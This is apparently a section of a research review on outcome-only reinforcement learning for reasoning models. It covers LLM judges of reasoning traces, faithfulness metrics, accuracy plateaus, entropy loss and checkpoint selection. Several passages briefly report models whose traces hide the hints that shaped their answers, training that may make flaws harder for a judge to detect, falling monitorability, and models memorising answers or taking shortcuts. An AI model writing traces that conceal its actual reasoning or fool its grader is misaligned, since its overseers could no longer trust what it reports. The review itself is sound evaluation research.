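Wen and colleagues relied on a single 8B model to judge traces. To limit its mistakes, they ran it three times on each trace and combined the verdicts under a lenient, a majority and a strict rule.

Requiring a trace to pass all three checks reduces the effect of the judge's random mistakes, but doesn't catch errors the judge consistently misses. If its mistakes were independent, a judge that wrongly passed a flawed trace 20% of the time would do so three times in a row only 0.8% of the time. But all three checks use the same model with the same instructions, and a model that can't identify why a step is wrong may miss the error every time.

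Wen and colleagues also report that at least one of the three rules gave the correct result on every difficult case they examined by hand. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because whenever the three checks disagree, the most lenient rule passes the trace and the strictest fails it, so one of them must be right.

The judge did catch real errors in the case studies. One 2024 AIME problem asks for the distance from a point inside a tetrahedron to its faces. The untrained Qwen2.5-32B wrote a wrong formula for the volume and swapped two squared lengths in a determinant. It never calculated the distance, but it gave the correct final answer, 104. The judge identified both errors, although it gave the wrong positions for the swapped entries.

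These examples show that the judge can reject bad traces from the untrained model. To compare the two models fairly, it also has to be about as accurate on traces from the trained model. The invented figures below show why, assuming that the judge wrongly fails 10% of sound traces.

| Traces that are really flawed | Share of flaws the judge detects | Traces the judge calls flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 31% |
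| 15% | 80% | 20.5% |
| 30% | 50% | 22% |

If the judge's accuracy stays constant, its figure understates the improvement but moves in the right direction. Halving the flaws lowers the figure from 31% to 20.5%. But the figure also falls, to 22%, if training only makes the flaws harder to spot without removing any.

That possibility is realistic, because the contractors in Kirchner and colleagues' study made more mistakes when judging solutions from later in training. But the judge played no part in the reward for Wen and colleagues' models, so training did not directly reward traces that fooled it. The trained model also kept its lead on the AIME under the strictest of the three rules. The improvement is credible, but it needs confirmation from human graders who do not know which model wrote each trace.

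### How well models find faulty steps

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) points out that ProcessBench and PRM-Bench, two early tests of finding errors in reasoning, consist mostly of elementary problems. A judge's score on these tests is therefore little help in deciding whether to trust that judge on competition problems. The paper also finds that smaller models have shortcomings as proof checkers compared with frontier models, and develops prompts to address them.

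*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, built from frontier models' answers to recent, open-ended mathematics questions. People spent more than 500 hours labelling the individual steps. When 29 models were tested on labelling the steps or finding the first error, open models did worse than closed ones, with a few exceptions. This result is a reason for caution about CoT-Pass@K, whose judge is a small open model. However, it does not directly measure that judge's accuracy on AIME problems, which have a single numerical answer and are usually easier to check than open-ended proofs.

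The errors that judges miss also follow a pattern. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) examined a grader based on OpenAI's o3 model. The grader scored proofs more than one point too high in 10.8% of cases and more than one point too low in 12.2%, so its errors roughly balanced. But it tended to give too much credit to proofs that were structured like the marking scheme or that built an elaborate argument on an unchecked assumption. It sometimes treated a false claim that ruined the whole proof as merely a missing justification. Outcome-only training often makes traces longer, and if it also makes them look more like formal solutions, a judge like this could score them more leniently as training goes on.

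The grader also made the most errors on o3's own solutions, misgrading 28.9% of them, which suggests some bias when a model grades its own work. Wen and colleagues' judge came from a different developer than the models it assessed, but it was built on a later Qwen model, so it may share some of their tendencies.

Judges are more reliable for comparing models than for assessing single traces. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tested an automatic proof grader on 170 models and found a correlation of 0.87 with human experts, but it still recommends human checks to guarantee the accuracy of individual grades. Average scores can rank models well even when many single grades are wrong, because averaging over many proofs cancels random errors, though not errors that always favour the same style.

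Judges assess reasoning better when they are asked narrower questions. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) replaced one general judge with five specialised ones, one for the final answer and four for different kinds of faulty step. Together they reached an F1 score of 0.93 (1 is perfect) against human labels, though they still missed some subtle errors. Tu and colleagues add that small prompt changes, such as moving an instruction or reordering the options, can shift a judge's scores by as much as the gains researchers report. They recommend repeating the evaluation with altered prompts and publishing how much different judges agree. Kim and colleagues published each judge's scores separately, and all three judges ranked the methods in the same order.

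### Correct answers and graded proofs

Final-answer accuracy can overstate how many problems a model solves with sound reasoning. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), a study of olympiad problems, concludes that models often reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning. If this happens at the rate Ye and colleagues found, a model that answers 60% of the questions correctly has a sound solution to only 44% of them.

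The size of the gap depends on what graders count as a flaw. Experts for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) labelled each proof as correct or incorrect, using written rules for how many omissions and mistakes a correct proof could contain. They marked fewer than 3% of the proofs as uncertain, so clear rules can make yes-or-no grading workable. But stricter rules on omissions would have made the gap larger for the same proofs.

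*QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level mathematics, used a finer scale, on which a fundamental logical failure scores 0.25 and a fault in the exposition scores 0.9. The 48 graders had PhD-level training and assessed only problems from fields in which they had published. Where possible, two graded each problem independently, and a third settled disagreements. This is a much stronger check than one annotator reviewing 50 traces, but it took more than 1,000 hours.

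A scale like this could show what improved in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Their judge gave a single yes or no and counted missing steps as errors, as well as false ones. So the share of sound traces might have risen because the model made fewer mistakes, or because it wrote out steps it had previously skipped. Both are useful, but only the first means the reasoning became more accurate.

Graders also need a rule for valid proofs that take a different route from the reference solution. *QEDBENCH* told its experts to give such proofs full credit, but *FaithRL*'s sentence-by-sentence comparison could score them lower. If GRPO led a model to use valid methods that were not in the reference solutions, the share of faithful steps could stay flat while the reasoning improved.

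### What sufficiency and causal importance leave out

Yu and colleagues describe sufficiency as a permissive measure. A trace passes if the reader's answers with and without the question agree, even if both are wrong. The instructions tell the reader to reply "no answer found" if it cannot follow the trace, so under the published formula a trace the reader could not follow either time would pass.

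A trace could also pass the sufficiency test by repeating the question, because the reader could then solve the problem itself. Yu and colleagues developed a stricter version of the test, which removes paraphrases of the question, but they used it to assess models trained with extra rewards. The finding that sufficiency fell in 17 of 40 tasks comes from the looser version, so some of the traces that scored well may still have been too vague to check.

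Their other evidence of quality is not fully independent. They used GPT-4o-mini to check whether traces contained concrete steps, explicit calculations and varied language, and found that traces with high sufficiency scored better on these features. They had also used GPT-4o-mini to measure sufficiency, so the two results could share the same errors.

Causal importance can be measured without a judge, but the score depends on how the trace is laid out. In the earlier example, the egg trace had four cutting points and a score of 0.27. Suppose the model adds text to check its answer, which creates four more cutting points but doesn't change its confidence. The total divergence is the same, but it is now averaged over eight points, so the score falls to 0.13. The answer still depends on the first half of the trace as much as before. R1-Zero learned to check its work more often during training,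 and this habit could lower its score on this measure.

Longer traces tended to score higher. In the 1.5B version of Qwen2.5, length had a correlation of 0.70 with causal importance and 0.59 with sufficiency. This makes sense if the shortest traces were empty phrases, but it also means that a change in either score may partly reflect how much the model writes.

Very low scores are easier to interpret, so the 18 tasks that ended with a causal importance below 0.1 are better evidence than the small changes on other tasks.

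### Findings that hold under more than one measure

The weakening link between trace and answer has the broadest support. It appeared in grade-school mathematics as measured by a program, in questions about images as judged by a language model, and in many of the puzzles as measured by the model's own probabilities. These measures have different weaknesses. For example, a missing conclusion could lower the program's score, but it would not make a model's answer independent of the text before it. The link did not weaken on every task, since causal importance rose on some puzzles.

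Two studies support the claim that reasoning improves on difficult mathematics. Wen and colleagues' judge rated more traces as sound, and Yu and colleagues' two measures both rose on the hardest MATH problems. The studies agree only partly, because neither of Yu and colleagues' measures tests whether a step is true. The narrower claim that flawed reasoning becomes rarer among correct answers depends on one judge, and *FAPO* did not find this with its own judge.

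Claims that outcome-only training produces false steps have the weakest support. The collapse of the smaller chess models looks like false reasoning or missing reasoning, depending on the scoring rule. In grade-school mathematics, where the program checked the calculations that the models actually wrote, the effects were small and mixed. The evidence that outcome-only training can disconnect a trace from the answer is stronger.

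## Whether accuracy stops rising, and what happens to reasoning when it does

During outcome-only training, accuracy usually rises quickly at first, then more and more slowly. It is less clear whether accuracy ever stops rising. Researchers have restarted gains in a model that seemed to have reached its limit, and the level at which a run flattens depends on the model, the training questions and the details of the algorithm. There is much less evidence about the reasoning traces at this late stage, because studies of long runs have mostly tracked accuracy.

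### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a formula that could predict the result of a long run from its early stages. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, a GPU-hour being one hour of work by one processor. They mainly trained a model with eight billion parameters on mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, the model answered 1,000 held-back problems 16 times each. Accuracy on those problems followed this curve:

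R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here R is the accuracy after C GPU-hours of training, R₀ is the starting accuracy, and A is the ceiling. The midpoint M is the amount of training that produces half of the total gain, and the exponent B sets how steeply accuracy climbs.

Suppose a model's accuracy starts at 0.20, with a ceiling of 0.60 and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours. The table shows it for two values of the exponent.

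| GPU-hours | Accuracy if B = 1 | Accuracy if B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4,000 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 16,000 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 64,000 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

With an exponent of 1, going from 1,000 to 4,000 hours adds 0.12 to accuracy. The next fourfold increase adds about 0.06, and the one after that adds less than 0.02. On a test of 30 questions, such as the AIME, that last gain is about half a question, so a developer would see a plateau even though the curve is still rising.

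Khatri and colleagues trained the 8B model for 100,000 GPU-hours, or 7,400 steps. When they fitted the formula to the first half of the run, the resulting curve closely matched the second half.

The ceiling depends on the training set-up as well as the model. Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Chance is unlikely to explain that difference, because three repeats of one recipe gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other. Larger batches and a longer limit on responses also raised the ceiling, although they slowed early progress. Many other choices changed only how fast the model approached the ceiling. These effects also overlap. When Khatri and colleagues undid one choice at a time in their finished recipe, including the extra precision, most versions reached a similar ceiling.

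A model can also stop improving on one test while still improving on another. In runs with small batches, accuracy kept rising on held-back problems from the training collection but stalled early on other benchmarks.

### Whether the ceiling is real

The formula has a built-in ceiling, so a good fit does not prove that accuracy will level off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a simpler formula, in which accuracy rises by the same amount each time the computing is multiplied by a given factor. In the invented case with an exponent of 1, the simpler formula would fit the results at 1,000 and 4,000 hours perfectly, but would predict 0.64 at 16,000 hours, where the formula with the ceiling gives 0.58. The simpler formula must fail eventually, because it would predict accuracies above 1 after about a million hours, but it could hold for as long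 as anyone can afford to train.

Cheng and colleagues fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps of two training runs that started from Qwen3-14B-Base, then continued the runs to step 350. The formulas were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, the scores of the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the formula without a ceiling. The model that also trained on 5,000 coding problems levelled off, and the formula without a ceiling increasingly overestimated its scores. The change in training questions apparently caused the plateau, but the evidence is thin because there was only one run of each kind.

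Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, also warn that a fitted ceiling is unreliable unless the run continues long enough to reach it. Most runs stop well before that, so their fitted ceilings are forecasts, and each applies only to the training recipe used in that run.

### Questions that no longer provide a signal

Gains slow partly because an improving model produces more groups of entirely correct answers, which give GRPO no signal. With 16 responses per question, a question that the model gets right half the time almost always produces a mix of correct and wrong answers. At a success rate of 90%, about 19% of groups are entirely correct, and at 99%, about 85% are. Similarly, on very hard questions where the model succeeds 1% of the time, about 85% of groups are entirely wrong.

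Khatri and colleagues tried two remedies. They left uniform groups out of each update, and they permanently removed any question the model had answered correctly at least 90% of the time. Each change raised the fitted ceiling, which suggests that uninformative questions had been holding accuracy down. The second change may hurt reasoning, because a removed question can no longer help correct flawed traces that lead to its right answer.

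Uniform groups can also stop a model from recovering after a failure. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) describes a 7B model whose accuracy on the MATH-500 test fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000, then stayed near zero. Its responses had grown until they reached the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required box fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Once nearly every response failed, the model had no differences in reward to learn from in most updates. Kirchner and colleagues saw a similar drop in accuracy when their model's solutions reached the maximum length, and in both cases the traces became unusable at the same time as the answers.

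### Loss of variety

Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model produces, so a model that keeps producing the same ones has little left to learn from. Researchers usually measure the variety of a model's responses by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. For two possible tokens, the entropy is 0.69 if each has a probability of 50% and 0.06 if the probabilities are 99% and 1%.

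Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy dropped sharply early in training and that accuracy stopped rising as it ran out. They summarised the relationship between accuracy R and entropy H as:

R = −a × e^H + b

The constants a and b come from fitting the formula to data. If a were 0.2 and b were 0.8, accuracy would be 0.26 at an entropy of 1, 0.47 at an entropy of 0.5, and 0.60 at zero. Since entropy can't fall below zero, 0.60 would be the ceiling. On this account, a model gains accuracy as it loses variety, and the gains stop when no variety is left.

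Entropy falls because most of the tokens that training reinforces were already likely, and making them likelier reduces variety. Reinforcing a rare token has the opposite effect. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise concludes that tokens with a positive advantage are the main cause of the decline. It also finds that models that lose more entropy are worse calibrated, meaning their confidence is a poorer guide to whether they are right.

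If the loss of entropy causes the plateau, preventing that loss should raise accuracy. Cui and colleagues tested this with two versions of a method that limits updates on the tokens that contribute most to the loss of entropy. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running the method in the verl training library, reports the results on seven benchmarks. The better version raised the average score over ordinary GRPO from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7B model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32B model. Once entropy under GRPO had stopped falling, entropy under this version was more than ten times higher.

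More recent evidence suggests that entropy is less decisive. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, one training method drove entropy almost to zero early on, yet the 7B model trained with it still scored 71.0% on MATH-500. Methods that preserved more entropy did not consistently score higher, and the best method depended on the model's size and how accuracy was measured. Entropy is also hard to control. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that sampling more randomly delays its collapse but does not prevent it. Cui and colleagues' restriction may have helped in ways that average entropy does not capture, such as by affecting which tokens keep their variety.

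### Missing knowledge

A model may also stop improving because it lacks knowledge that a reward can't supply. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, used GRPO to train three models of three to eight billion parameters on chess puzzles. Their accuracy levelled off at around 25% to 30%. Specialised chess models with an Elo rating of 1800, roughly that of a strong club player, solve 66.5%.

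Better examples of reasoning did not remove the plateau. Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models on 1,000 traces from OpenAI's o3 before reinforcement learning. The models then wrote much fuller analyses, but the Qwen model reached a similar level of accuracy and the Llama model did worse than before.

The untrained models showed very little knowledge of chess. Hwang and colleagues gave them a position and one to five legal moves, and none ever wrote the resulting position correctly. Asked to choose the better of two moves, the instruction-tuned versions were right 52% to 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

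These tests show that the models lacked knowledge, but not that this caused the plateau. Models of this size are also not limited to 30%, since Qwen3-8B reached 51% in Kim and colleagues' chess study with a similar reward and no example traces. However, that study used a newer model and more than twice as many training positions, and its puzzles may have been easier.

Shen and colleagues tested the effect of knowledge more directly by controlling how much chess their models had learned. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on varying amounts of human play. They then trained all the models with the same kind of SFT, followed by GRPO with a reward only for solving a whole puzzle correctly. Models with more pretraining reached higher accuracy for the same amount of reinforcement learning, and improved faster. A 1B language model showed the same pattern in mathematics when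 its pretraining varied from 10 billion to 200 billion tokens.

Accuracy kept rising with more reinforcement learning in these chess experiments, so they show that prior knowledge affects how much a model gains from training, but not that it sets a ceiling on accuracy. When compute was limited, Shen and colleagues got better results by using nearly all of it for pretraining. As the compute for their 20-million-parameter model grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32%.

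### Longer runs and larger groups

Some accuracy plateaus disappear when developers change the training method. ProRL (2025) prolongs reinforcement learning on a mixture of reasoning tasks. It controls entropy and occasionally resets the reference copy that keeps the model from changing too much. According to Khatri and colleagues, a 1.5B model trained this way for about 2,000 steps made large gains, found strategies beyond its original abilities, and rivalled larger models on some benchmarks.

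These gains eventually stopped too. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later version of ProRL plateaued after 3,000 steps, and that its mathematics performance got worse with further training. Performance rose again when they continued from the same checkpoint with 512 responses per question instead of 16, so the plateau was not the limit of what the model could learn.

A larger group of attempts is more likely to include a rare correct answer, and so to provide a training signal. If a model solves a question 1% of the time, about 15% of groups of 16 attempts include at least one correct answer, compared with more than 99% of groups of 512.

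Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. Their theorem follows a single update in a simplified model where each token is either correct or incorrect. Raising the probability of correct tokens in the sample helps, and so does lowering the probability of incorrect ones. But probabilities must add up to 1, so the update also changes tokens that did not appear in the sample, and this can take probability away from correct ones. For a token with probability p, the size of this side effect depends on:

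p² × (1 − p)^N

N is the number of samples, and the second factor is the chance that the token never appears in them. For a token with a probability of 1%, this chance falls from 0.85 with 16 samples to 0.006 with 512, so the side effect almost vanishes. In a simulation with 128,000 tokens, of which 10,000 were correct, small samples sometimes made correct tokens less likely, but this no longer happened with very large samples.

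The theorem gives a reason to expect more correct answers, but not sounder reasoning. If all 512 responses contain the same harmless slip, such as the one about dozens in the egg problem, a larger group will not help remove it.

### Fast saturation and memorised answers

The reward during training can reach its maximum long before a model is good at new questions. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* by training models on as few as eight problems. They defined the saturation step as the first step at which the average reward reached 99% of its highest value in the run. The table gives the results for mathematics, with gains in percentage points on MATH-500.

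| Model | Saturation step | Gain by that step | Further gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 0.9 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | −1.9 |

The Llama model earned nearly full reward soonest but gained least on new problems. In all three models, most of the improvement came before saturation. The figures for further gain need some caution. The paper defines this gain as the best score from saturation onward minus the score at saturation, which cannot be negative, yet the Llama entry is.

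Slower saturation also did not always mean larger gains. The general Qwen model saturated much earlier than the mathematical one but gained slightly more on MATH-500. The mathematical model gained more on a set of science questions that were not part of this training (10.5 points against 7.0).

Rahman and colleagues suspected that the Llama model was memorising answers. To test this, they replaced the correct answers to a chosen fraction of the training problems with the model's own most common wrong answers. The Llama model's training reward rose almost as quickly when many of the answers were wrong as when all were correct, but its performance on new problems suffered once half were wrong. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers wrong.

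Rahman and colleagues then looked for a property of the starting model that would predict whether it generalises, meaning that it improves on questions outside the training set. Variety did not predict this, since the Llama model's responses were more varied than Qwen's but it saturated sooner. This fits poorly with the view that models stop improving because they run out of variety, but the research behind that view measured variety by entropy, which concerns the choice of each token, while Rahman and colleagues grouped whole responses by meaning.

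The property they identified was faithfulness. They used a language model to judge whether each trace was faithful, meaning that it contained the information needed to justify the answer and was logically consistent with it. In mathematics, a much smaller share of the Llama model's correct responses was faithful.

The evidence is less clear outside mathematics. On science questions, nearly all the models had high faithfulness, and on graph puzzles the Qwen and Llama models were similarly faithful. Variety among faithful responses distinguished the better model in those cases. A developer would therefore need to measure both faithfulness and variety. The comparison covers only two families of models.

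Rahman and colleagues also tried to improve the weak model before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Llama3.2-3B on 43,500 mathematics problems, with either full reasoning traces or final solutions only. The full traces raised faithfulness, delayed saturation and led to larger gains on new questions. Another 52 billion tokens of mathematical pretraining strengthened the effect but was not a substitute for the traces. This is good evidence that preparation matters, but it does not isolate faithfulness as the cause, because long worked solutions can also teach a model useful methods.

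Further reinforcement learning probably won't help much once the training reward and the scores on new questions have both stopped rising. BroRL is a partial exception, since Liu and colleagues got a model at that stage to improve again by sampling more answers to each question.

### Gains on easy questions and losses on hard ones

Average accuracy can keep rising while a model makes no progress on the hardest questions. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* by training a 1.5B Qwen model on the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set. They compared its success rate on each question before and after training, using 256 responses per question.

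The model's gains on the training problems depended strongly on how often it had answered them correctly before training. Its success rate rose by an average of 36.6 percentage points on problems it had answered correctly 65 to 128 times out of 256. The rate rose by only 0.6 points on those it had answered correctly one to four times, and by 0.5 points on those it had never answered correctly.

Much of this is due to GRPO's training signal. If a model solves a question twice in 256 attempts, a group of eight responses has only about a 6% chance of including a correct one. The question therefore has almost no influence on training, and updates for easier questions can make correct answers to it even less likely.

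Of the questions in the MATH-500 test set that the model answered correctly one to four times before training, it got 16.7% wrong on every attempt afterward. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues conclude that improving on easier questions made the model worse on the hardest ones. But some of these losses would have appeared without training. A question with a true success rate of 1 in 256 will yield no correct answers in a new batch of 256 attempts more than a third of the time. The group also probably contained only about 18 questions, judging by the reported percentages, so 16.7% would be three questions. The finding that the model did not improve on hard questions is well supported, but the evidence that training made it worse on them is weaker.

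Cheng and colleagues found that training can either lower or raise the share of problems a model solves in many attempts. Their Qwen model, trained on mathematics, usually solved fewer problems than the untrained one when both had 1,024 attempts at each. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the untrained model rarely solved, training raised ordinary accuracy from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Shen and colleagues found that on hard chess puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes led the model to choose correct moves it had almost never chosen before, but it also reinforced wrong ones.

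### Reasoning traces late in training

Flawed traces can persist behind correct answers late in training, as they did in Wen and colleagues' run and in *FAPO*'s. How openly traces disclose what influenced the answer seems to level off. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues gave models questions with hints and checked whether the traces acknowledged the hints that had influenced the answers. Outcome-only training increased disclosure at first, but the improvement stopped well short of full disclosure.

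Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, examined larger training runs. They found that reinforcement learning did not substantially reduce monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect particular features of a model's behaviour by reading its trace. OpenAI said in September 2026 that monitorability had fallen in its newer model GPT-6 Astra, but that alone does not show that outcome-only rewards were the cause.

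Training can narrow the range of strategies a model uses even if the reasoning in each response remains clear. Cheng and colleagues collected 16 responses to each of 240 questions before training and another 16 after, then used a language model to identify the strategy in each response. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the model used three strategies before training and the same one in all 16 responses afterward. This narrowing does no harm if the remaining strategy is sound and efficient, but it becomes a problem when a new question needs a strategy that the model has largely stopped using.

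After training, about 13% of the model's responses used a strategy that had not appeared in any of the untrained model's 16 attempts at the same question. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that these strategies were new to the model, but training had at least made it much more likely to use them.

A model can also improve in other ways while its accuracy stays flat. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) studied a chess model that reasons internally, without writing a trace. Its accuracy reached a plateau much like the one Hwang and colleagues had found, but reinforcement learning still reduced its illegal moves and eliminated its false claims of checkmate. A developer watching only the accuracy curve would have missed these improvements, though a program can easily check for both faults.

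## Choosing a checkpoint by accuracy alone

Once accuracy has levelled off, a developer has many checkpoints that answer about the same number of questions correctly. Developers usually keep the one with the highest accuracy on questions outside the training set. This rule ignores the reasoning trace, so it doesn't account for any decline in the traces along the plateau. Kim and colleagues report the most direct evidence of this problem, from two pairs of chess checkpoints, though one pair is close to a tie.

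### The usual procedure

*Credit Where It Matters* (2026), a study of AI agents that work in a computer terminal, follows a typical procedure. For each training method, the researchers tested checkpoints at intervals on a set of validation tasks and kept the one with the highest success rate. They then ran the chosen checkpoints on the benchmarks whose scores they report. They point out that getting worse late in training doesn't lower a method's reported scores, because they can evaluate an earlier checkpoint.

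Choosing a checkpoint by accuracy helps when a model's accuracy collapses during training. In a run like the one in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, where accuracy fell to almost zero, a developer who always kept the last checkpoint would end up with a useless model.

The validation and final test questions need to be separate because the checkpoint that does best on a set of questions has usually been a little lucky on them. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) used 150 items to compare six checkpoints and another 945 to measure the chosen one. The choice was easy because the checkpoint from step 100 had the highest rate of outputs that rendered and the highest scores on four measures of similarity. But all five measures concern the finished output, so their agreement is little evidence about any reasoning before it.

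### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

If two checkpoints always give the same answers but write different reasoning traces first, their accuracy is the same, and testing them on more questions won't reveal a difference.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a general version of this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-back data. The equation x + y = 10 is underspecified in the same sense, because x = 5 and y = 5 satisfy it as well as x = 9 and y = 1 do. Likewise, a procedure that checks only held-back performance will return an arbitrary one of the models that do well, even if only a few of them work the way the developer wants.

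D'Amour and colleagues examined how often this matters by training sets of models that differed only in arbitrary details, such as the random seed that sets a model's starting values. The models covered image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Models with about the same performance on held-back data often behaved very differently on stress tests, which use specially designed inputs to probe a particular behaviour.

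Some stress tests compare performance across groups of cases, and some use data that differs from the training data in a known way. Others change one thing about an input and check whether the output changes as it should. The chess experiment in which Kim and colleagues reordered the win rates in a trace is similar to this last kind, except that they edited the model's own text instead of the question.

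Underspecification differs from a real conflict between accuracy and the behaviour a developer wants. D'Amour and colleagues cite an example of such a conflict, a skin-cancer model that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink carried information about the doctors' judgement, so the most accurate model on those images would have to use it. In an underspecified problem, an equally accurate model without the defect exists, but nothing in the procedure favours it.

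Bad traces in chess look more like a result of underspecification than of a conflict between accuracy and good reasoning, because models that were also rewarded for checkable claims reached about the same accuracy with much more consistent traces. At OpenAI, Kirchner and colleagues had to give up some accuracy to keep solutions legible, which looks more like a conflict. If the problem is underspecification, a developer may be able to consider the traces when choosing a checkpoint without losing accuracy. But the developer can choose only among the checkpoints a run produced, and an outcome-only run may not contain one that is both accurate and reasons well.

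The experiments by D'Amour and colleagues also predate this kind of training and mostly compared separate runs. They give good reason to suspect that equally accurate checkpoints differ in other ways, but not to expect later checkpoints to be worse.

### Two pairs of chess checkpoints

Kim and colleagues compared two checkpoints from each of two outcome-only runs, one with Qwen3-8B and one with R1-Distill-Llama-8B. These models had no SFT on the chess template, so they are not the ones in the main before-and-after comparison. One checkpoint in each pair was the most accurate of its run. The other was an earlier checkpoint, taken from the step at which a different model, trained with extra rewards for its reasoning, had reached the same accuracy. This rule did not depend on the quality of the earlier checkpoint's traces, so it should not have favoured them.

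The table gives the overall score from each language-model judge, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model and checkpoint | Accuracy | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, earlier | 0.500 | 2.779 | 2.307 | 2.745 | 2.610 |
| Qwen3-8B, most accurate | 0.507 | 2.713 | 2.323 | 2.710 | 2.582 |
| Llama-8B, earlier | 0.532 | 2.545 | 2.182 | 2.492 | 2.406 |
| Llama-8B, most accurate | 0.539 | 2.418 | 2.065 | 2.318 | 2.267 |

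For the Llama model, all three judges preferred the earlier checkpoint on all four scales. These twelve results aren't independent, because the judges rated the same traces and their scales overlap. Still, it would be odd for three judges from different developers to agree so completely if the traces were equally good. The average gap was 0.139, or about 3.5% of the range of possible scores.

The Qwen result is much weaker, with a gap of 0.028, and Claude slightly preferred the later checkpoint. On average, the earlier checkpoint was better only in fluency, by 0.17, and slightly worse on the other three scales. Without fluency, the later checkpoint would have led by 0.02. The fluency scale penalizes circular and repetitive writing, so the later traces may have been more repetitive, which fits the loops that Kim and colleagues found in some of this model's output. The result does not suggest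 that the chess analysis got worse.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the most accurate checkpoint is often judged to reason worse than an earlier one, and they connect this to shortcuts that models pick up as training continues. Their evidence for "often" comes from two models, one with a clear difference and one with a near-tie. Two checkpoints are also too few to establish a trend. If judged quality moves up and down by 0.1 between neighbouring checkpoints, a gap of 0.139 could appear in a run with no overall decline.

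No published study seems to have replicated this comparison. The closest evidence comes from studies that followed the traces through a single run. A developer who chose a late checkpoint would have got less legible traces in Kirchner and colleagues' run but sounder ones in Wen and colleagues'.

### Whether the later checkpoints were more accurate

In both models, the later checkpoint gained 0.007 in accuracy. With 1,000 independent test positions, an accuracy of 0.507 has a standard error of √(0.507 × 0.493 / 1,000), or about 0.016, which is the typical error from testing on a random sample of positions. If the two checkpoints had been tested on different samples, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 0.022, three times the gain.

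Testing both checkpoints on the same positions gives a more precise comparison, since an easy set raises both scores. Positions that both get right, or both get wrong, then drop out of the calculation. Let b be the number of positions that only the later checkpoint gets right, c the number that only the earlier one gets right, and n the total. Then:

Gain = (b − c) / n

Standard error ≈ √(b + c) / n

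Suppose the checkpoints disagree on 99 of 1,000 positions, with the later one correct on 53 and the earlier one on 46. The gain is 0.007 with a standard error of 0.010, so the comparison is more than twice as precise as before but still inconclusive. A gain of this size would be significant at the usual 5% level only if the checkpoints disagreed on at most nine positions, with the later one correct on eight and the earlier one on one. Two checkpoints from the same run are unlikely to agree that closely when each fails on about half of the positions.

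The real test set is larger than this. It contains 1,000 puzzles, and Kim and colleagues split each puzzle's sequence of moves into several positions, but they don't give the total. If there were three per puzzle, the set would have 3,000 positions and the standard error of a single accuracy score would fall to 0.009. However, positions from the same puzzle are related, and a model that finds the first move is more likely to find the next. The usual correction divides the number of positions by:

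1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of positions per puzzle and ρ is the correlation between results for positions in the same puzzle. With three positions and an assumed correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1.6. The 3,000 positions are then equivalent to about 1,875 independent ones, and the standard error is 0.012.

If the checkpoints disagreed on a tenth of the positions, a gain of 0.007 would need about 8,000 independent positions to reach two standard errors. An unpaired comparison would need about 41,000. The later checkpoints' scores may also be slightly too high, since they were the highest in their runs. If the same positions were used to choose and measure these checkpoints, part of the gain is due to chance.

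So the results don't establish that the later checkpoints were better at chess. For the Llama model, this strengthens the case against choosing by accuracy alone, because a developer would have accepted worse-rated traces in return for a gain that may not exist. But it also means the comparison is at most an example of reasoning getting worse while accuracy stays about the same, not while accuracy rises.

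### An unstated checkpoint in the main results

Kim and colleagues report a win-rate error of 0.452 for Qwen3-8B in their main results, but over 0.90 by step 200 in the appendix. The choice of checkpoint may also explain this conflict, but they don't say which step the lower figure comes from.

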